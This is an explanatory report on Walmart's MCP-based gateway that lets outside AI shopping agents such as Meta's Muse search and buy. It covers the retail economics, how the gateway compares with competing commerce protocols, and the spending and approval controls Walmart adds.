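Suppose Walmart makes $5 on an ordinary online order, including advertising, and $3 on an order through an agent. If agents place 1,000 orders, Walmart makes $3,000. If 500 of those customers would otherwise have ordered on its website, it gives up $2,500 and comes out $500 ahead. If 700 would have, it gives up $3,500 and comes out $500 behind. Walmart therefore gains only if it would otherwise have missed more than 40% of the orders.

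If Amazon also makes $5 on an ordinary order but loses more advertising income, it might make only $2 on an agent's order. More than 60% of agents' orders would then have to be extra for Amazon to gain, which is harder for a company that already has so many online shoppers. These figures are invented, but they show why it could make sense for Walmart to open its store to agents and for Amazon to block them.

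Amazon loses few orders by blocking Muse as long as customers are willing to open Amazon's app themselves. If many customers began to insist on using agents, Amazon would lose orders to stores that let Muse in.

#### When stores become interchangeable

An agent can check several stores in seconds, so a customer has less reason to stick with one out of habit. If Walmart sells a detergent for $20 and another store sells it for $19, the agent may choose the other store without the customer thinking about it. In a YouGov poll that EMARKETER cites, 42% of American adults said they would be somewhat or very likely to let an agent buy for them if it guaranteed the best possible price. Even if an agent brings these customers to Walmart, they might leave when another store offers a lower price.

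Walmart is better placed for this kind of competition than most shops because it already competes on price. Danker told investors that Walmart appears so often in Gemini and ChatGPT because of its combination of range, price and speed. But winning on price could mean selling more while earning less on each sale. The gateway gives Walmart some protection because it can find a customer's usual products without giving the agent their purchase history. At another store, the agent would have to identify those products again, unless it had kept its own records.

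#### What agents may charge

OpenAI charged merchants a fee on purchases made through Instant Checkout. Walmart didn't disclose what it paid, according to Parameter's *Walmart partners with OpenAI to enable ChatGPT shopping feature*. It also isn't known whether Meta receives a commission on Muse's orders.

Even a small fee could become a problem once customers rely on an assistant. Sucharita Kodali, a retail analyst at Forrester, warned that retailers may pay "a toll on someone else's highway" for sales they could have made on their own sites, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Tightens Platform Access as AI Shopping Agents Expand*. If most of Walmart's online customers came through Muse, Meta could raise its fee and Walmart would struggle to refuse. Working with several assistants reduces this risk because Walmart could direct customers to another one.

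Amazon may eventually make similar deals. PYMNTS reports that Amazon has signalled openness to working with outside agents and advertised a corporate partnerships job for someone with experience in shopping by agents. Its current policy may partly be a way to negotiate better terms. Amazon can hold out longer than most retailers because a shopping agent that can't buy from Amazon is much less useful to American customers.

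## Why the gateway is built on the Model Context Protocol

Walmart doesn't appear to have said publicly why it chose MCP for the gateway. In its October announcement, it explained why agents need a faster route than the website, but almost any direct connection would have been faster. Walmart probably chose MCP because its own agents had used it for more than a year and because ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude already supported it.

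### What Walmart's engineers have said about MCP

The best evidence comes from 2025, when Walmart was reorganising the AI agents it had built for its own use. Suresh Kumar, its global chief technology officer, told The Wall Street Journal that MCP "wasn't super widespread" when Walmart started building agents, according to eWeek's *Walmart’s Simplifying Shopping & Operations With AI ‘Super Agents’* (2025). Walmart was therefore making its older agents conform to the standard.

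Walmart had many agents to convert to the Model Context Protocol. By late August 2025 it had about 200 agents for specific tasks, according to SiliconANGLE's *Walmart embraces agentic AI with major machine learning platform upgrade* (2025). If each agent had its own way of reaching the company's stock, payroll and order systems, a change to one system could break dozens of them.

Desirée Gosby, Walmart's vice-president of emerging technology, said at a 2025 conference covered by VentureBeat that Walmart divides its systems by area and works out how to "wrap those things as MCP protocol" so that agents can use them. Wrapping means putting a layer of software in front of an existing system. For example, Walmart's website must already check some internal system to find out whether a coffee is in stock. An MCP server can send an agent's query to the same system and return the answer, so Walmart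 doesn't have to rebuild its stock records for agents.

Sravana Karnati, who runs Walmart's technology platforms, gave a similar reason in SiliconANGLE's *Walmart bets on AI agents to rewire developer workflows* (2025). He said MCP lets the company reuse interfaces and services it has already built.

Gosby and Karnati were talking about Walmart's internal systems, so their reasons for using MCP may not be the reasons the gateway uses it. Kumar's comments in Tech Brew's *Innumerable AI agents can overwhelm* (2025) are more relevant to the gateway. He said Walmart planned to make its agents fully interoperable with outside systems. For instance, Sparky might continue a shopping trip that a customer had started on another site, or Walmart's assistant for employees might ask an agent at the insurer Aetna about health benefits.

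In both of Kumar's examples, Walmart's own agent takes part in the conversation. On the gateway, an outside agent can search and buy without talking to Sparky. Walmart's internal platform also supports Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents that would have suited Kumar's examples better. Walmart may have preferred MCP for the gateway because a product search returns data in a fixed format, while in a conversation between two language models, either model could misinterpret the other.

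### From Anthropic's project to a shared standard

Anthropic released MCP as open source in November 2024, according to ITPro's *Anthropic says MCP will stay 'open, neutral, and community-driven'*. OpenAI, a competitor, adopted it in March 2025, and Google announced support the following month.

By December 2025, MCP had 10,000 active servers and more than 97 million monthly downloads of its software kits, according to Model Context Protocol (2025). The download figure overstates the number of people using MCP because automated systems often download the same kit each time they rebuild a program. For Walmart, it probably mattered more that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude could all act as MCP clients.

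That month, Anthropic donated MCP to the new Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. OpenAI and the payments company Block also contributed projects. The top tier of members includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. Amazon therefore helps to fund the standard that Walmart uses to admit Muse, which Amazon blocks from its own store. The Agentic AI Foundation (2026) announced that it had 305 members by 22 October 2026.

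The foundation's board handles its budget and membership, while MCP's maintainers decide what goes into the specification. Anthropic no longer owns the project, but it still has some influence through David Soria Parra, one of the lead maintainers, who co-created MCP there.

MCP is therefore "Anthropic's protocol" only in the sense that Anthropic created it. Walmart doesn't need Anthropic's permission to run an MCP server, and messages between Muse and Walmart don't pass through Anthropic's computers. Claude gets no special access to the gateway either.

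Shared control would make MCP a safer choice for a retailer that works with several competing AI companies. Karnati said Walmart was careful to be "vendor-agnostic" about cloud computing, so that its developers could use the same tools with any provider. Walmart may have wanted the same freedom with shopping agents.

### How many connections a shared protocol saves

If ten agents each need a custom connection to each of five retailers, developers have to build 10 × 5 = 50 connections. With a shared protocol, each agent needs one client and each retailer needs one server, for a total of 10 + 5 = 15 implementations. Adding an eleventh agent would require five more connections without the protocol, but only one more client with it.

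*Explaining UCP* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google's engineers use the same argument for their own shopping standard, the Universal Commerce Protocol. With MCP, much of the work was already done. If all ten agents already have MCP clients, only the five servers need to be built.

In practice the saving is smaller, because MCP doesn't standardise the tools themselves. One store's search might take a postcode and return prices in dollars, while another takes a store number and returns prices in cents. A quantity of 2 might mean two packs of nappies at one store and two single nappies at another. A language model can often work out such differences from the tools' descriptions, so the developer may not have to write new code for each store, but still has to test whether the model handles the differences correctly.

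Invented figures show how much this matters. Suppose each custom connection takes 20 days to build, and so does each MCP client or server:

| Approach | Building | Extra work for each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom connections | 50 × 20 = 1,000 days | Included | 1,000 days |
| MCP with identical tools | 15 × 20 = 300 days | None | 300 days |
| MCP with different tools | 15 × 20 = 300 days | 50 × 8 = 400 days | 700 days |

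Eight days of testing and adjustment per pair would cut the saving from 70% to 30%, and 14 days would eliminate it.

A shared protocol also doesn't remove the commercial work. Walmart still has to decide whether to admit each agent, and its lawyers may have to negotiate with each large agent maker. Muse is the only agent publicly known to use the gateway, so Walmart has saved little to date by building one server for many agents. The savings should grow if it admits more.

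### What the other shopping standards cover

Walmart had at least three alternatives to a gateway with its own MCP tools: OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol, the Universal Commerce Protocol, and a private interface. These cover different parts of a purchase, so choosing one doesn't necessarily rule out the others.

| Option | What it standardises | What each store still decides |
|---|---|---|
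| Model Context Protocol | How an agent finds and calls tools, and how a customer grants access | Which tools exist and what they do |
| Agentic Commerce Protocol | At first, checkout inside an assistant; since March 2026, mainly how products appear there | How its own checkout works |
| Universal Commerce Protocol | The steps of a purchase, from finding products to following the order | Which of those steps it supports |
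| Private interface | Nothing beyond one company | Everything |

#### The Agentic Commerce Protocol

OpenAI and the payments company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol in 2025 for Instant Checkout, the feature Walmart later dropped. Under the protocol, the store remained the merchant of record, the business that legally makes the sale.

OpenAI found Instant Checkout too inflexible and in March 2026 refocused the protocol on helping customers find products, Grocery Dive reported. Retailers including Target, Best Buy and Home Depot had connected to it for that purpose, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2026).

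The protocol would have been an odd choice for the gateway in October because the gateway's main job is completing purchases, and OpenAI had moved its focus away from that.

#### The Universal Commerce Protocol

In January 2026, Google announced the Universal Commerce Protocol, which Walmart helped develop. It covers much more of a purchase than MCP does. *Shopping Protocols for AI Agents* lists the kinds of information the protocol defines, including customer accounts, product features, prices, loyalty rewards, payments and delivery.

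According to the Agentic AI Foundation, a store and an agent first find out which functions they both support. A small shop might support product search and checkout but not loyalty accounts. An agent that has learned the standard's version of a cart can use it at any store that supports that version, which would remove much of the extra work of connecting each agent to each store.

That benefit depends on how many sites adopt the protocol, and Rijo reported in September that only 26 had. MCP had 10,000 servers nine months earlier, though most were unrelated to shopping.

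#### A private interface

With a private interface, Walmart could have designed every message to suit its own systems, but each agent maker would have had to write software that worked only with Walmart. A start-up might not do that even for such a large retailer, though Meta might.

The gateway is a compromise between a private interface and a shopping standard. It uses the public Model Context Protocol (MCP) for its messages, but as far as is known, Walmart designed the tools. A developer who already has an MCP client can connect without building a new one, but still has to learn how Walmart's carts and orders work.

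#### Using several standards for one order

The Universal Commerce Protocol can run over MCP. When a customer then asks for ground coffee, the agent sends an ordinary MCP tool call, and the Universal Commerce Protocol defines the format of its contents, such as the product list and the cart. Stripe's *Machine payments and the protocols behind agentic commerce* similarly assigns finding tools to MCP and checkout to the Universal Commerce Protocol.

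A store could add Google's Agent Payments Protocol to record what the customer agreed to buy. It could also send its product information to ChatGPT through the Agentic Commerce Protocol while Muse places orders through MCP. All three protocols could use the same stock and price records, so the store wouldn't need a separate shop for each.

### Why Walmart built a gateway when it already backed another standard

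Walmart may have built the gateway's tools to follow the Universal Commerce Protocol, in which case the gateway and the protocol would not be rivals. Walmart's announcement doesn't mention the protocol, and there is no public evidence that the tools follow it, but a developer admitted to the gateway could tell from the list of tools.

If Walmart did design its own tools, it probably wanted features that a general standard doesn't provide. For example, the gateway can find a customer's usual detergent without giving the agent their purchase history, and Agent Profiles are specific to Walmart accounts. The companies behind a shared standard would have to agree on how such features work at every store, while Walmart could design them alone and change them during the beta.

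The two projects also set out to solve different problems. Google wanted a standard that any agent and any store could use, and PYMNTS's *Google Debuts ‘Universal’ Protocol for Agentic Commerce* quotes it as aiming for a "common language" for agents and systems. Walmart wanted one entrance to its own store, where it could decide which agents to admit. That goal explains why Walmart needed a system for admitting agents, but not why it would need different tools, since a store that uses the Universal Commerce Protocol can still refuse agents.

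Walmart is also backing another standard, the Personal Agent Protocol. The AI company Sierra announced it on 6 October, two weeks before Walmart announced the gateway, and is developing it with Meta, Walmart, Shopify, Stripe and others, according to PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026). The protocol covers how a customer's agent finds a company, signs in and starts dealing with it. The company then decides whether the customer's agent uses the company's website, its programming interfaces or its own agent.

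The gateway could be one of those routes. Muse might one day use the Personal Agent Protocol to find Walmart and sign in, then use MCP to search for coffee. Neither company has said that Muse works this way. The first draft of the Personal Agent Protocol came out only on 9 October, which left little time to base a launch on it.

Other companies also back more than one protocol. *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026) points out that Stripe and Shopify also take part in a rival protocol run by Visa. *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (PYMNTS, 2026) advises merchants not to wait for one protocol to win, because there probably won't be a single winner. That advice is easier for Walmart to follow than for a shop with two developers, because Walmart has the resources to support four standards and drop two of them later.

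Agent makers will have more work if other large retailers also build MCP servers with their own tools. With 20 such retailers, an agent maker would have to test its agent against 20 different carts. A shared set of tools would be more efficient for the industry, but Walmart has little reason to wait for one, since agent makers will probably adapt to a store of its size.

### What Walmart had to add to MCP

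Walmart's engineers had already found that MCP needs other controls around it. In LeadDev's *How LLMs became Walmart’s on-call engineer* (2026), a team described an MCP tool for the staff who support Walmart's theft-detection system at more than 5,000 stores. Staff could ask whether a particular checkout camera was working instead of searching several dashboards. The team says this cut the time to investigate a problem from more than 15 minutes to under two.

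In May 2026 the tool still ran on the engineers' own computers. MCP had connected the language model to the systems, but the team planned to add access controls based on each person's job and a log of every query and action before using the tool more widely.

The gateway has the same needs, with the added difficulty that other companies run the agents. Agent Profiles and the agent terms fill different gaps:

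| What MCP leaves open | What Walmart adds | How Walmart can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| How much an agent may spend | A spending limit in the Agent Profile | Refuse the order or ask the customer |
| Whether the customer approves an order | Approval of every order by default | Hold the order until the customer approves it |
| How the customer can tell an agent's orders apart | A separate purchase record | Label each order when it arrives |
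| Whether an order matches what the shopper intended | A rule in the agent terms | Investigate complaints and block the agent |
| Whether an agent seeks more data than it needs | A rule in the agent terms | Limit what the tools return, or block the agent |

Walmart can apply the profile's controls to each order, even if the agent is careless or dishonest. The rule on intent is harder to enforce because it depends on a conversation that Walmart usually can't see.

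Spending limits also go beyond what the Personal Agent Protocol currently supports. Its first draft offers only read-only or write access and leaves finer limits for later, according to *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026) from the independent tracker poppy.md. An agent with write access could presumably order a $14 coffee or a $900 television unless the store set its own limit.

Shared standards may eventually take over some of these controls. If customers could set one $100 monthly limit for Muse across Walmart, Target and Home Depot, they wouldn't have to set three separate limits that together allow $300. But the stores would need a way to share the running total, so each would learn something about what the customer spends elsewhere.

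Standards bodies will find it harder to agree on who is responsible for an agent's mistakes than on who gets access. Neely (2026) notes in *Sierra Personal Agent Protocol* that a protocol can set rules for access without settling that responsibility.
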